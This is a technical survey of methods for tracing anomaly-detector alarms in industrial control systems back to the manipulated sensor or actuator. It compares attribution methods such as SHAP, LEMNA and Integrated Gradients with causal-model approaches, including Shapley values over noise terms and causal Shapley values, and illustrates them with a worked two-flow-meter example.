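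Later work describes the same problem with timing. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* reports that many detectors still raise an alarm only once an attack has begun to affect the system significantly. In a simulation of oil wells, *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) found that waiting after the alarm improved the diagnosis. Its model identifies the type of cause, not the sensor, and at the moment of the alarm it mislabelled 58% of attacks as faults or environmental effects.

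Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, repeated part of the 2024 study. They trained an LSTM with the same number of layers, units and past readings, and averaged the attributions over the 50 readings after the alarm. On SWaT, AvgRank was 0.291 for SHAP, 0.302 for LEMNA and 0.359 for LIME, which never ranked the manipulated variable first. These scores cover one plant, whereas Fung and colleagues pooled three. Avdalović and colleagues did not test raw-error ranking, Integrated Gradients or the aligned window. Other later tests on SWaT, including those by Franco de la Peña and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues, use different detectors and measures. The evidence comparing raw error with attribution under two timings therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 study.

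### Large manipulations and on/off valves

With the aligned window, larger manipulations were easier to locate. For SHAP, the logarithm of a manipulation's size had a correlation of −0.50 to −0.60 with the manipulated variable's position in the list, depending on the network. Size accounts for roughly 25% to 35% of the variation in SHAP's rankings. Fung and colleagues point out that this limits the methods' value, because a large manipulation tends to be obvious without them.

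The type of component mattered as well. These are again the ranges of AvgRank for the three networks, with the aligned window:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.152–0.162 | 0.306–0.385 | 0.330–0.361 |
| Saliency map | 0.160–0.197 | 0.047–0.059 | 0.281–0.330 |
| SHAP | 0.149–0.181 | 0.039–0.059 | 0.275–0.333 |
| LEMNA | 0.084–0.085 | 0.034 | 0.248–0.291 |

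For continuous actuators, such as a valve that can be 40% open, SHAP was far better than raw error. Fung and colleagues suggest that attribution methods capture relations between sensors and actuators that the raw errors do not show. This could happen when an attacker holds a valve at one position. The network can soon predict that position from the valve's own recent readings, so the valve's error shrinks. The flow behind the valve keeps drifting, so the largest error appears at the flow meter. But the network's prediction for the flow depends partly on the valve's position, so an attribution method that starts from the flow meter can lead back from this effect to its cause, the valve.

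On/off actuators were hard for every method. An AvgRank of 0.3 corresponds to about 15th place among 51 variables, which is too low to appear in a top-ten list. Treating fixed states as ordinary numbers may be the cause, but two other differences could also explain the result. First, manipulations of valves that switch often are small when measured in standard deviations. Second, SWaT's actuators are pumps and valves with fixed states, so most of the continuous actuators probably belong to the simulated chemical process, where every manipulation was at least two standard deviations in size. Fung and colleagues tested size and type separately, not together.

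Attacks on several variables at once generally lowered accuracy, and so did gradual attacks. In five simulated cases that all three networks detected, Fung and colleagues compared a sudden jump to a false value with a slow ramp to the same value. With the CNN, the average delay before the alarm grew from 200 to 1,232 seconds. SHAP's AvgRank rose from 0.223 to 0.362. LEMNA's rose from 0.117 to 0.551, which is about what random ordering would give. The AvgRank for raw error rose less, from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are very few, but they suggest that LEMNA's lead over SHAP depends on attackers making abrupt changes, as most of those in the public recordings do.

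### Combining three rankings

Because raw error did better on sensors and at the moment of the alarm, and the attribution methods on continuous actuators and with the aligned window, Fung and colleagues combined them. They normalised the raw error E, the saliency map S and the LEMNA score L, and added them up:

- for a sensor: E + S + L
- for an actuator: E + β × (S + L)

A β above 1 gives the two attribution methods more weight for actuators. For the CNN, the best values were between 1.5 and 3.25 in all three plants and with both timings. At most moments the combination had a lower AvgRank than any of its three parts, including after a real alarm, when the start of the attack is unknown. The combination worked best with β = 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

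Some of this gain may come simply from ranking actuators higher. With β = 2.5, the weights add up to 6 for an actuator and 3 for a sensor, so the formula as printed moves actuators up the list whatever the attack. That would help in this collection, where raw error tends to rank manipulated actuators low. Fung and colleagues also chose β using the same attacks on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller at a new plant.

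A sample run for SWaT attack 1, published with the paper's code, shows why a combination can still be attractive. Raw error ranked the manipulated variable first with the aligned window and third at the alarm, while SHAP ranked it 10th and 15th. But averaged over a longer series of readings, raw error's rank was about 12 with one timing and 14 with the other. The saliency map averaged about 2 and 1, and the combination about 4 and 3. The saliency map alone would have been better for this attack, but an operator could not have known that beforehand.

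### How far the results bear on cause

The study grades rankings against what the attackers changed in the plant, not against what influenced the detector. When a method ranks the manipulated variable first, the operator gets the right answer. The better methods did much better than chance, so in this limited sense attribution carries information about causes.

But AvgRank doesn't show how a method produced its ranking. In the two-meter example, SHAP lists Y first and X second. If the attacker forced X in the plant where X drives Y, the manipulated variable ranks second and scores 1. If the attacker forced Y in the plant where Y drives X, the manipulated variable ranks first and scores 0.5. The detector, the readings and the SHAP values are the same in both cases, so the better score doesn't mean SHAP was any better at identifying which variable drives the other. The average over the two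 attacks is 0.75, the same as random ordering gives with two variables.

The study also does not establish why the rankings fail. AvgRank records only the position of the manipulated variable, not which variables ranked above it. A list with a flow meter at the top that reacted normally to a closed valve can get the same score as one with an unrelated pump from the other end of the plant at the top. The first error would come from correlation or downstream effects, while the second might come from a false alarm, a window of mostly normal readings or a badly handled on/off state.

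SHAP beat raw error in most cases on the benchmark, where nothing could react to the manipulation, but lost to it on the attacks, where the plant could react. This fits the first explanation, but the contrast could have other causes, because the benchmark also removed all ordinary prediction error, fixed the size of the change and filled the whole window with it. The gain from the aligned window is just as hard to interpret, because that window contains more of the attack when the alarm was early and less of the reaction when it was late. For the CNN, just leaving out the early alarms improved SHAP's AvgRank from 0.224 to 0.168, almost the same as the 0.167 it reached with the aligned window.

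The spread of the disturbance through the plant cannot by itself account for SHAP's errors. At the alarm, SHAP and LEMNA explain the same output of the same network from the same 50 readings, so the disturbance has spread equally far for both. Yet after late alarms, LEMNA's AvgRank was only about half to two thirds of SHAP's.

One could run the same manipulation twice in a simulator, once letting the process react and once keeping every other variable as it would have been without the attack. Any difference between the two rankings would then come from the reactions. The Tennessee Eastman simulator already produces the data needed for the first run.

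### Whether imperfect rankings help operators

Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate the usefulness of hypothetical lists of components. The practitioners came from electricity transmission, manufacturing and the control of unmanned vehicles, among other fields, and all had experience with rule-based anomaly detection. A list of ten components scored 2.86 out of 5, between "slightly" and "moderately" useful, if it omitted the manipulated component in 20% of attacks, and 1.57 if it did so in 40%. A list of 20 components with 10% omissions scored 3.14. At the moment of the alarm, ten-component lists ranked by raw error omitted the manipulated component in 28% to 34% of attacks across the three networks, so they would probably score between 1.57 and 2.86.

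Fung and colleagues considered the middle error rates roughly typical of their combined ranking for SWaT, and concluded that operators would find it moderately useful. This is fair for a list of 20, but the shorter lists scored below 3 at those rates. The participants also judged the method from written figures, without having used it during an incident. Two of them said that operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a method that is often wrong. Three complained that existing detectors already raise too many false alarms. An attribution method cannot fix this, because it ranks the components for a false alarm just as it does for a real one.

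The same researchers later interviewed 18 people who protect industrial control systems (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). They found that AI-based detectors are uncommon, partly because plants collect limited data and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. Practitioners also often struggle to diagnose alarms, and the researchers propose building AI tools for that task.

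## Tracing an outlier to its root cause with a structural causal model

The two flow meters give the same readings and the same anomaly score whether X drives Y or Y drives X, so no ranking built from the detector alone can put the right meter first in both plants. A structural causal model specifies which variable drives the other. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use such a model to trace an outlier, an unusually extreme value, back to the variable that departed from its own equation. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) developed this method into the version that later papers extend. Neither paper deals with industrial plants, but the readings of 2 and 3 in the two-meter example come from the 2019 paper.

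### Recovering the noise terms

An analyst who knows a variable's equation and has all the readings can calculate its noise term. In an equation like Y = X + N, the noise term N is the reading of Y minus the value predicted from X.

In the plant where X drives Y, X has no cause in the model, so its noise term is its reading, 2. Y's noise term is 3 − 2 = 1. Both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation, so X's is 2 standard deviations from its average and Y's is 1, which makes X the root cause. In the plant where Y drives X, Y's noise term is 3, or 2.12 standard deviations, and X's is 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, or 0.71 standard deviations, so Y is the root cause. The calculation identifies the correct cause in both plants because the analyst specified the causal direction in the model.

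Noise terms similarly distinguish a falsified flow meter from a closed inlet valve, although both attacks left the same squared error at the meter.

An unusual noise term shows where something went wrong, but not what. Budhathoki and colleagues take it as a sign that either the equation did not hold for that record or the noise behaved unexpectedly. An attacker who forces the flow at X to 2 replaces X's mechanism, but the calculation treats this as a noise term of 2. If the attacker had forced the flow to 0.5, nothing in the record would have looked unusual.

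### Outlier scores

To compare variables, the analyst needs a common scale. Janzing and colleagues define the outlier score of a value x as

S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x)

The probability is for normal operation, and the logarithm is natural. "Extreme" can mean far from the average or high on any existing anomaly score. A score of 3 or more occurs about 5% of the time, and a score of 10 or more about once in 22,000 readings.

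Standard deviations don't provide such a scale. If Y = X³, then X fully determines Y, but as X grows, Y's distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations, grows faster than X's. Their outlier scores are the same, because Y is extreme exactly when X is.

The conditional score, S(y | x), uses the distribution of Y when its direct causes have their observed values. It measures how unusual Y's noise term is. For the two meters, with "extreme" meaning far from the average:

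| Value | Probability of a value at least as extreme | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X = 2 | 0.046 | 3.09 |
| Y = 3 | 0.034 | 3.38 |
| Y = 3, given X = 2 | 0.317 | 1.15 |

Y has the highest score, but its conditional score is low because a flow of 3 is ordinary when X is at 2. X has no causes in the model, so its conditional score is still 3.09.

The conditional score does not use a variable's effects, whereas many detectors predict each sensor from all the others. In the three-sensor chain, such a detector attributed part of the anomaly to X1, upstream of the physical change at X2. The sensors read 0, 4 and 4, but their noise terms are 0, 4 and 0, so only X2 stands out.

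### Two shortcuts that can fail

Blaming the largest outlier without using the equations would pick the wrong meter, Y, in the two-meter example. Still, an outlier rarely causes a much larger one. Janzing and colleagues prove that if X has a score of at least c, the probability that Y's score is at least c + d is at most e^(−d). This is because Y reaches c + d with a probability of at most e^(−c−d), while X reaches c with a probability of e^(−c), so Y can reach c + d in at most a fraction e^(−d) of the cases in which X reaches c. The gap between the two meters is only 0.29, for which the bound is 0.75, so it isn't surprising. A gap of 3 would have a probability of at most 5%. But the bound applies to one pair of variables, and if a disturbed valve affects 20 sensors, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the valve's score by that much can be much higher.

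The other shortcut, traversal, follows the graph's arrows back from the alarm through anomalous variables and stops at the one furthest upstream. The result depends on the analyst's cut-off for "anomalous". With a cut-off of 2.1 standard deviations, Y counts as anomalous and X does not, so traversal stops at Y.

Traversal can fail even when the cut-off is reasonable. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia et al., 2024) gives an example in which a variable A has a weak effect on B, with B = 0.1 × A + noise. A is at −3 and B's noise term is at 3, so B is at 2.7. Both are outliers, and traversal identifies A as the root cause. But B would have been at 3 if A had been at its average, so A's low value made B less extreme.

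### Shapley values over noise terms

Conditional scores identify unusual noise terms, but an unusual noise term may have had no effect on the sensor the operator is concerned about. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore choose a target variable and divide its outlier score among its own noise term and the noise terms of the variables upstream of it.

With Y as the target, the analyst keeps some noise terms at their observed values and draws the rest from normal operation. The calculation needs the probability that Y is then at least 3 away from its average of 0:

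| Noise terms kept at their observed values | P(Y at least 3 from average) |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.034 |
| X's only | 0.159 |
| Y's only | 0.0228 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing X's noise term first raises the probability from 0.034 to 0.159, a gain of log(0.159/0.034) = 1.54. Fixing it second raises the probability from 0.0228 to 1, a gain of 3.78. X's share is the average of the two gains, 2.66. For Y's noise term, the gains are −0.40 if it is fixed first and 1.84 if it is fixed second, so its share is 0.72. The shares add up to Y's outlier score of 3.38, and X ranks first.

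The gain is negative because a side stream of 1 is too small to explain the outlier. With the side stream fixed at 1, Y can be this extreme only if X is at least 2 or at most −4, which is less likely than Y being this extreme when both flows vary.

This method uses SHAP's formula, but the players are noise terms instead of readings, which makes the answer causal. When SHAP replaces X's reading, Y's reading stays the same, although in the plant a different flow at X would also change Y. Replacing X's noise term changes X and, through the equation, Y. The result shows how likely Y would have been to reach 3 if X had behaved normally. With readings as the players, marginal Shapley values would assign the whole 3.38 to Y's reading and none to X's. In the plant where Y drives X, Y has no causes, so the method correctly assigns all 3.38 to Y's own noise term.

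Using noise terms also removes the need to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP. The model assumes that the noise terms are independent, so drawing one conditional on the others is the same as drawing it on its own. Any combination of normal noise terms is also one the plant could produce.

Budhathoki and colleagues show that if an event requires several independent conditions at once, the share of each is minus the log of its probability, so the rarest condition gets the largest share. Suppose a tank overflows only when it is nearly full, which happens 10% of the time, and a level switch fails, which happens one time in 1,000. The shares are 2.3 for the level and 6.9 for the switch.

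The shares can also be counterintuitive. Suppose Y = 100 × X + N, both noise terms are at 2, and only high values of Y count as extreme. X supplies 200 of Y's 202, but each noise term gets half of the score. The shares depend only on whether Y would still reach 202, and returning either noise term to its average would bring Y below that, even though returning N to its average lowers Y only to 200. Budhathoki and colleagues say that this effect fades quickly as the number of variables grows.

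### What the model must get right

The method needs a correct graph without loops, correct equations, and a way to recover each noise term from the readings. It can't recover the noise term for a level sensor that has reached the top of its range, because many noise values would give the same reading.

A hidden common cause makes noise terms correlated. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that the attribution is still valid if the equations are right. But when an analyst fits the equations to data by regression, the hidden cause distorts them. For example, an unlogged change of operating mode in a plant could make one sensor appear to drive another.

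Even the right graph and unlimited data don't always determine the equations. Okati and colleagues give an example with two variables, X and Y, that are each 0 or 1. In the first model, Y is a coin flip that ignores X. In the second, Y equals the coin flip when X is 0 and its opposite when X is 1. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of X, so no observation or experiment on the two variables can distinguish the models. But if X is also a coin flip, it gets none of Y's outlier score in the first model and half of it in the second. Analysts usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming additive noise.

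Okati and colleagues also object that the method relies on the fitted equations at extreme values, where there is little normal data to fit them. In addition, a score estimated by counting normal records cannot exceed the natural log of the number of records. SWaT has seven days of normal data at one record a second, which limits the score to about 13.3, and all noise terms outside the recorded range would tie at this value.

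Falsified readings can also make a working sensor look suspicious. Suppose an attacker falsifies only the reading of X2 in the three-sensor chain, so the sensors show 0, 4 and 0. The noise terms calculated from these readings are 0, 4 and −4, so X3 looks as suspicious as X2. But X3 is working correctly, because it depends on the real quantity at X2, which never changed. A correct model would treat that quantity and its reading as separate variables, but the plant's log contains only the reading.

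### Tests on simulated graphs and rivers

Janzing and colleagues tested the conditional score on random graphs of 18 variables, most of them with non-linear equations. Each variable had a 15% chance of a disturbance, which shifted its noise term by a set number of standard deviations. Across 190 graphs, the conditional score separated disturbed variables from the rest better than the ordinary score did, whatever the size of the disturbance.

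The method was also applied to river flows in England, where three rivers meet just above a measuring station called New Jumbles Rock. On 16 March 2019 the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations above normal, but only 2.39 above what the three upstream stations predicted, so most of the peak had come from upstream. Three days earlier, conditional scores were very high at all four stations, possibly because of heavy rain that morning, which affects all four stations but is not in the causal graph.

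Budhathoki and colleagues tested the Shapley version on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. They fitted the equations to 2,000 normal records per graph, then produced ten outliers in each by setting one to five noise terms to values between 3 and 5. They scored the 10,000 rankings with NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order and lower when root causes are further down the list. With the correct graph, the method did better than ranking variables by how far each was from its average, regardless of how many top-ranked variables they scored. Deleting 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows lowered the method's scores, but not below those of the simple ranking. They warn against generalising from this, because completely wrong equations could produce worse results.

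They also returned to New Jumbles Rock. Because the weather affects all the stations, they didn't trust a regression. They assumed instead that the water passing the three upstream stations also reaches New Jumbles Rock, so the noise term is the flow there minus the sum of the upstream flows. The method attributed four extreme days mainly to the upstream stations, which agrees with the raw data. No one knows the true root causes, so this shows only that the results are plausible.

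### When the method blames the wrong variable

In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) tested when Shapley values over noise terms fail. They used four variables with noise between 0 and 1, added a disturbance to one of them and gave the method the true causal graph. The method often picked the wrong variable as the root cause when the disturbance was smaller than the average noise of 0.5. It also failed when the disturbed variable had almost no effect on the target, unless the disturbance was large. In one arrangement of the variables, it tended to pick a variable upstream of the disturbed one if the upstream variable's normal influence was stronger than the disturbance.

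Small disturbances matter in a plant because some attacks are nearly invisible in any single record. If an attacker holds the level reading LIT101 at 790 mm while the tank drains, each second's reading differs from the value its equation predicts by only the amount the level falls in one second. That difference may be no larger than ordinary noise, although the total over several minutes would be obvious.

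Yokoyama and colleagues added one, two or three false arrows to a graph and found that accuracy depended only on the size of the disturbance. It was about 66% for a disturbance of 0.5 and 99% for 0.9. They don't explain why, but a regression with enough data gives a superfluous cause a coefficient near zero, so an extra arrow changes little. Reversed arrows are more dangerous, and neither this test nor the one with deleted arrows covered them. If an analyst of the two meters draws the arrow from Y to X when X drives Y, the method attributes the anomaly to Y.

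The same paper compares the approach with LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. In a simulation, two variables, X1 and X3, influenced X2, which in turn influenced the target. Yokoyama and colleagues added a large disturbance to X1, and a black-box model then predicted the target badly. In 50 trials, LIME, Integrated Gradients and ranking by distance from average almost never attributed the largest share of the prediction error to X1. Most methods attributed it to X2, the most useful variable for predicting the target. Shapley values over noise terms identified X1 as the cause, even though the causal graph was estimated from data. The comparison did not include SHAP.

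The advantage was smaller on real data. The method ranked two upstream measuring points first and second when explaining errors in forecasts of inflow to a Japanese dam, but ranking by distance from average also put those two points at the top.

### Faulty links and Integrated Gradients over noise terms

Sometimes the fault is in the connection between two variables. If debris half blocks the pipe behind an open valve, the flow is 1.25 instead of 2.5. The standard method attributes the shortfall to the flow's noise term. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives each arrow its own noise term, so that the arrow from valve to flow can be the root cause. Its method, BIGEN, re-estimates the strength of each arrow from a batch of abnormal records and compares it with the normal strength.

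BIGEN also replaces Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, applied to noise terms. In the two-meter example, we can measure how extreme Y is by minus the log of its probability density, which is y²/4 plus a constant. With a baseline of 0 for both noise terms and observed values of 2 and 1, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to X and 0.75 to Y. If the inputs were the readings instead, it would attribute the entire 2.25 to Y. As with SHAP, changing the inputs from readings to noise terms is enough to rank the root cause first.

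BIGEN's main practical advantage is speed. Computing exact Shapley values took over two hours for targets with more than 20 upstream variables, while BIGEN needed less than a minute for about 200. On random graphs, BIGEN's average NDCG was 0.90 for faulty variables and 0.94 for faulty arrows, compared with 0.82 for both using Shapley values.

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which extends this to non-linear equations and to noise whose size depends on a variable's causes. Neural networks estimate the slopes, and the path back to normal takes many small random steps instead of a straight line. SIREN no longer needs the training data when it explains an outlier.

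Its published formula also multiplies each share by half the distance its noise term moved. On a straight line, this would change the shares of 1.5 and 0.75 to 1.5 and 0.375, which no longer add up to 2.25. The paper's proof of completeness treats this factor as a constant, although it differs between noise terms.

The SIREN paper compares six methods on simulated data, giving NDCG in percent. CIRCA ranks variables by the size of their noise terms, without Shapley values:

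| Method | Random graphs | Cloud services | Supply chain, top place only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| CIRCA | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Shapley values over noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Traversal | 51.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| Distance from average | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Every method that recovers noise terms beat ranking by distance from average, but the order among them changed with the data, so a plant operator couldn't tell from these results which one to choose. Shapley values were slightly ahead of SIREN on cloud services and well behind the much simpler CIRCA on random graphs. BIGEN had the best overall result in its own paper's supply-chain test but came second to last here, where the size of the noise varied.

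### Incomplete graphs and loops

Few plants have a complete causal graph, and estimating one from data is difficult. Several papers therefore describe methods that require less causal knowledge. Okati and colleagues propose one, TOCA, for cases with a single dominant root cause. It fixes the variables one at a time in causal order and selects as the root cause the one that produces the largest jump in the log-probability of the outlier. It needs far fewer calculations than Shapley values and works with any equations that match the normal data.

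TOCA gives the wrong answer for the two meters. Fixing X first produces a jump of 1.54 and then fixing Y produces a larger one of 1.84, so TOCA picks Y as the root cause. TOCA assumes a dominant root cause, which requires the other variables to contribute less than a quarter of the score, and this example breaks that assumption. If the attacker had forced X to 4 with the side stream still at 1, the jumps would have been about 6.0 and 1.8, and TOCA would have correctly picked X.

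The final version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) uses each variable's ordinary outlier score. If the analyst knows the causal graph, a form of traversal works without a cut-off. If not, picking the variable with the highest score as the root cause is a justified guess, because small outliers are unlikely to cause larger ones. Both results assume a single root cause and a graph with at most one route between any two variables. SWaT's backwash cycle probably violates the second assumption, since one phase change moves several valves and a pump that all affect the same flow. Where the assumptions hold, the paper supports the advice of Van den Kerkhof and colleagues to locate a fault by looking at each variable separately.

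*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) also argues that weak outliers cannot be responsible for strong ones. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use this principle to check a graph. If the graph implies that a weak outlier caused a much stronger one, the graph is probably wrong. This check wouldn't help with the two meters, whose scores of 3.09 and 3.38 are too close to rule out either direction.

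An analyst may know some of the arrows in the causal graph from plant diagrams. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (Ikram et al., 2025) shows how to use this partial knowledge. The method looks for relations between variables that changed when the failure began, and the number of tests grows only linearly with the number of variables.

Control loops are harder to handle because the other methods assume a graph without cycles. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that allows loops and doesn't need to know the graph. If the disturbance is strong enough, the method produces a shortlist of the true root causes and any of their direct causes that are in a loop with them. If someone tampered with the tank's inlet valve, the shortlist would also include the level reading, because the controller sets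 the valve according to the level and the valve changes the level. An operator could easily check both. The 2025 version of the paper reports that a single abnormal record is enough, but the equations must still hold during the anomaly, except at the root causes. They must also be linear, which excludes a controller that opens a valve at one level and closes it at another.

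## Adding a causal graph to SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Some methods use a causal graph to decide how to divide the detector's anomaly score among the inputs. They work with an existing detector, and several need only a rough order of causes and effects. For the two flow meters, the graph is a single arrow from X to Y, which is enough to move X from second to first in the ranking.

### Causes before effects

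SHAP averages over all the orders in which the inputs can join. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses only the orders in which every known cause joins before its effects, and fills in the missing readings as conditional SHAP does. If X drives Y, only the order that starts with X remains, so X gets 4.5 and Y gets 2.

The method does not satisfy symmetry, the rule that two inputs with equal contributions in every combination get equal values. The attributions still add up to the score minus its normal average. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when one variable completely determines another, because the analyst may want to give the cause all the credit. The analyst doesn't need the whole graph, since a single known cause and effect rules out half of the orders. With no causal knowledge, the result is ordinary conditional SHAP.

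They also describe a version that adds effects before causes, which favours immediate causes. For the two meters, it gives X 1.25 and Y 5.25. The causes-first version gives the same values in the plant where Y drives X, so an analyst who gets the direction of causation wrong will also reverse the ranking.

Their main example is a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Conditional SHAP gave sex a fairly small value. When age, sex, race and native country had to be added before education, marital status and the other features, sex got the largest value. Nobody knows the true contributions, so the example only illustrates how much a causal order can change the ranking of features.

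### Setting readings by intervention

Asymmetric values can still mistake correlation for an effect when two variables share a hidden driver. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, therefore replace conditioning with an intervention on the real quantities:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Keeping X at 2 now means forcing the real flow to 2, so the flow at Y also rises. Keeping Y at 3 means forcing the flow at Y to 3, which leaves X at its normal values because no arrow runs from Y to X.

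| Readings kept | Marginal SHAP | Causal, X drives Y | Causal, Y drives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X only | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Y only | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| X and Y | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If X drives Y, setting X adds 4.5 when X is set first and 3 when it is set second, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 3.75. Setting Y adds 3.5 when Y is set first and 2 when it is set second, which gives it a value of 2.75. If Y drives X, the values are about 2.1 for X and 4.4 for Y. The root cause ranks first in both plants, even though the detector and the readings are the same.

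Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. Of X's 3.75 points, 3 are direct, because the detector reads X itself, and 0.75 are indirect, through the flow at Y. All of Y's 2.75 points are direct. Marginal SHAP includes only direct effects, so it assigns 3 points to X in both plants.

The method also accepts a partial graph. The user sorts the variables into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The *shapr* software computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this kind of input.

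In SWaT, the tank level in stage 3 controls a pump in stage 1, so at least these two variables would have to share a group, and the six stages could not serve as the groups. Large groups weaken the method. If all variables are in one group, causal Shapley values equal conditional Shapley values when the variables influence each other, and marginal ones when they share a hidden common cause.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed them partly to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. This explanation is sensible, but there is no true answer to compare it with.

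### Whether the downstream meter should get a share

Most of Y's share comes from the side stream. With X at 2, the score averages 6.5, but it was 8.5 because the side stream happened to be at 1 and added to a flow that the attacker had already raised. For the attributions to add up, these 2 points must be assigned to some variable, and it is reasonable not to assign them to the attacker's valve.

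The other 0.75 is harder to justify because it comes from the order in which Y joins first. That order describes somebody forcing the second flow to 3 while X is normal, which nobody did. Heskes and colleagues defend averaging over both orders on the grounds that people seem to judge causes by imagining several scenarios. They add that asymmetric values are a better fit when events have a clear time order, because people then tend to blame the root cause. This applies to an attack spreading through a plant.

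Asymmetric values are more fragile, however. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. When the output is 1, each switch gets 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first switch to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first switch and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values don't change.

### Credit for arrows

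*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) argues that asymmetric Shapley values can hide a variable's direct effect on the model by crediting its causes instead, and that causal Shapley values make a cause share its credit with its effects. Its method assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph rather than to the variables. It follows one change at a time along a path to the model's output, credits every arrow on that path, and averages over the possible orders.

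For the two meters, with normal data as the reference, the results are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| X → detector | 3 |
| X → Y | 2.5 |
| side stream → Y | 1 |
| Y → detector | 3.5 |

The credit flowing into Y, 2.5 + 1, equals the credit flowing out. The two arrows into the detector carry 3 and 3.5, which are the marginal SHAP values. At the other end, 5.5 points leave X and 1 leaves the side stream, which is also what Shapley values over noise terms give for this score. (*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, from 2020, treats attribution to noise terms as a special case of a modified Shapley Flow.)

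Wang and colleagues call a cut through the graph an "explanation boundary" and treat everything beyond it as the model. A cut next to the detector therefore gives an explanation of the detector alone. An operator looking for a tampered valve needs the cut next to the sources, which gives an explanation of the plant and the detector together.

The Shapley Flow paper tests the method on linear models, for which the true direct and indirect effects can be calculated, and finds no errors. On simulated data with ten variables, marginal SHAP got the direct effects right but missed the indirect ones by 1.1 on average. Asymmetric values missed the direct effects by 1.2 and the indirect ones by 1.1. The true effects came from the same graph that the method used, so the test checks how the method divides credit, not whether the graph is correct. The paper's other example, a model that predicts survival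 from a health survey, uses a graph that the paper calls an oversimplification.

### Effects on a real quantity

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values. The formula is the same as for causal Shapley values, except that the target is a real variable T and not a model's output:

v(S) = E[ T | do(X_S = x_S) ]

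Jung and colleagues show that only this measure meets their requirements for a causal contribution. If the target is the flow at the second meter, X gets 2, because forcing X to 2 raises the average flow there from 0 to 2. The remaining 1 came from the side stream, which is not among the inputs. If the target is the anomaly score, the results are again 3.75 and 2.75.

Attributions can change completely depending on whether the target is the model's output or the real quantity it estimates. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values, like conditional ones, make a carbohydrate-rich breakfast seem to protect against diabetes, because the model's output depends on every input even though the disease does not. Similarly, when a model estimates the side stream from the two meters as y − x, the causal Shapley values are −1 for X and 2 for Y. When the target is the real side stream, do-Shapley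 gives both meters zero, because forcing either flow to a new value does not change the side stream.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph and requires that the data and the graph together determine the effect of every intervention. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that they only need to determine the effect of setting each variable alone. It also speeds up the calculation by using only what it calls irreducible sets, of which there are between n and 2^n for n variables. In a simple chain, setting the last variable makes all earlier settings irrelevant, so few sets remain. The speedup is probably small for an anomaly score, because the detector reads every sensor directly and no setting becomes irrelevant.

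### Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to gradient methods. Ordinary Integrated Gradients credits each variable for its own movement away from the baseline. The causal version trains a second model to predict each variable from its direct causes. It credits the predicted part of a variable's movement to those causes and only the rest to the variable itself.

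With a baseline of (0, 0), the readings along the line are 2α and 3α. The flow at X accounts for 2α of the second reading and the side stream for the other α. The detector's slopes are 4α for X and 3α for Y, which gives:

- X, direct: ∫ 4α × 2 dα = 4
- X, through Y: ∫ 3α × 2 dα = 3
- Y: ∫ 3α × 1 dα = 1.5

The ordinary method gives X 4 and Y 4.5. With a causal graph, X gets 7 and Y gets 1.5 if X drives Y, while X gets 1 and Y gets 7.5 if Y drives X. The total is 8.5 in every case. The basic formula follows effects along only one arrow in the graph, and an extension follows them along two.

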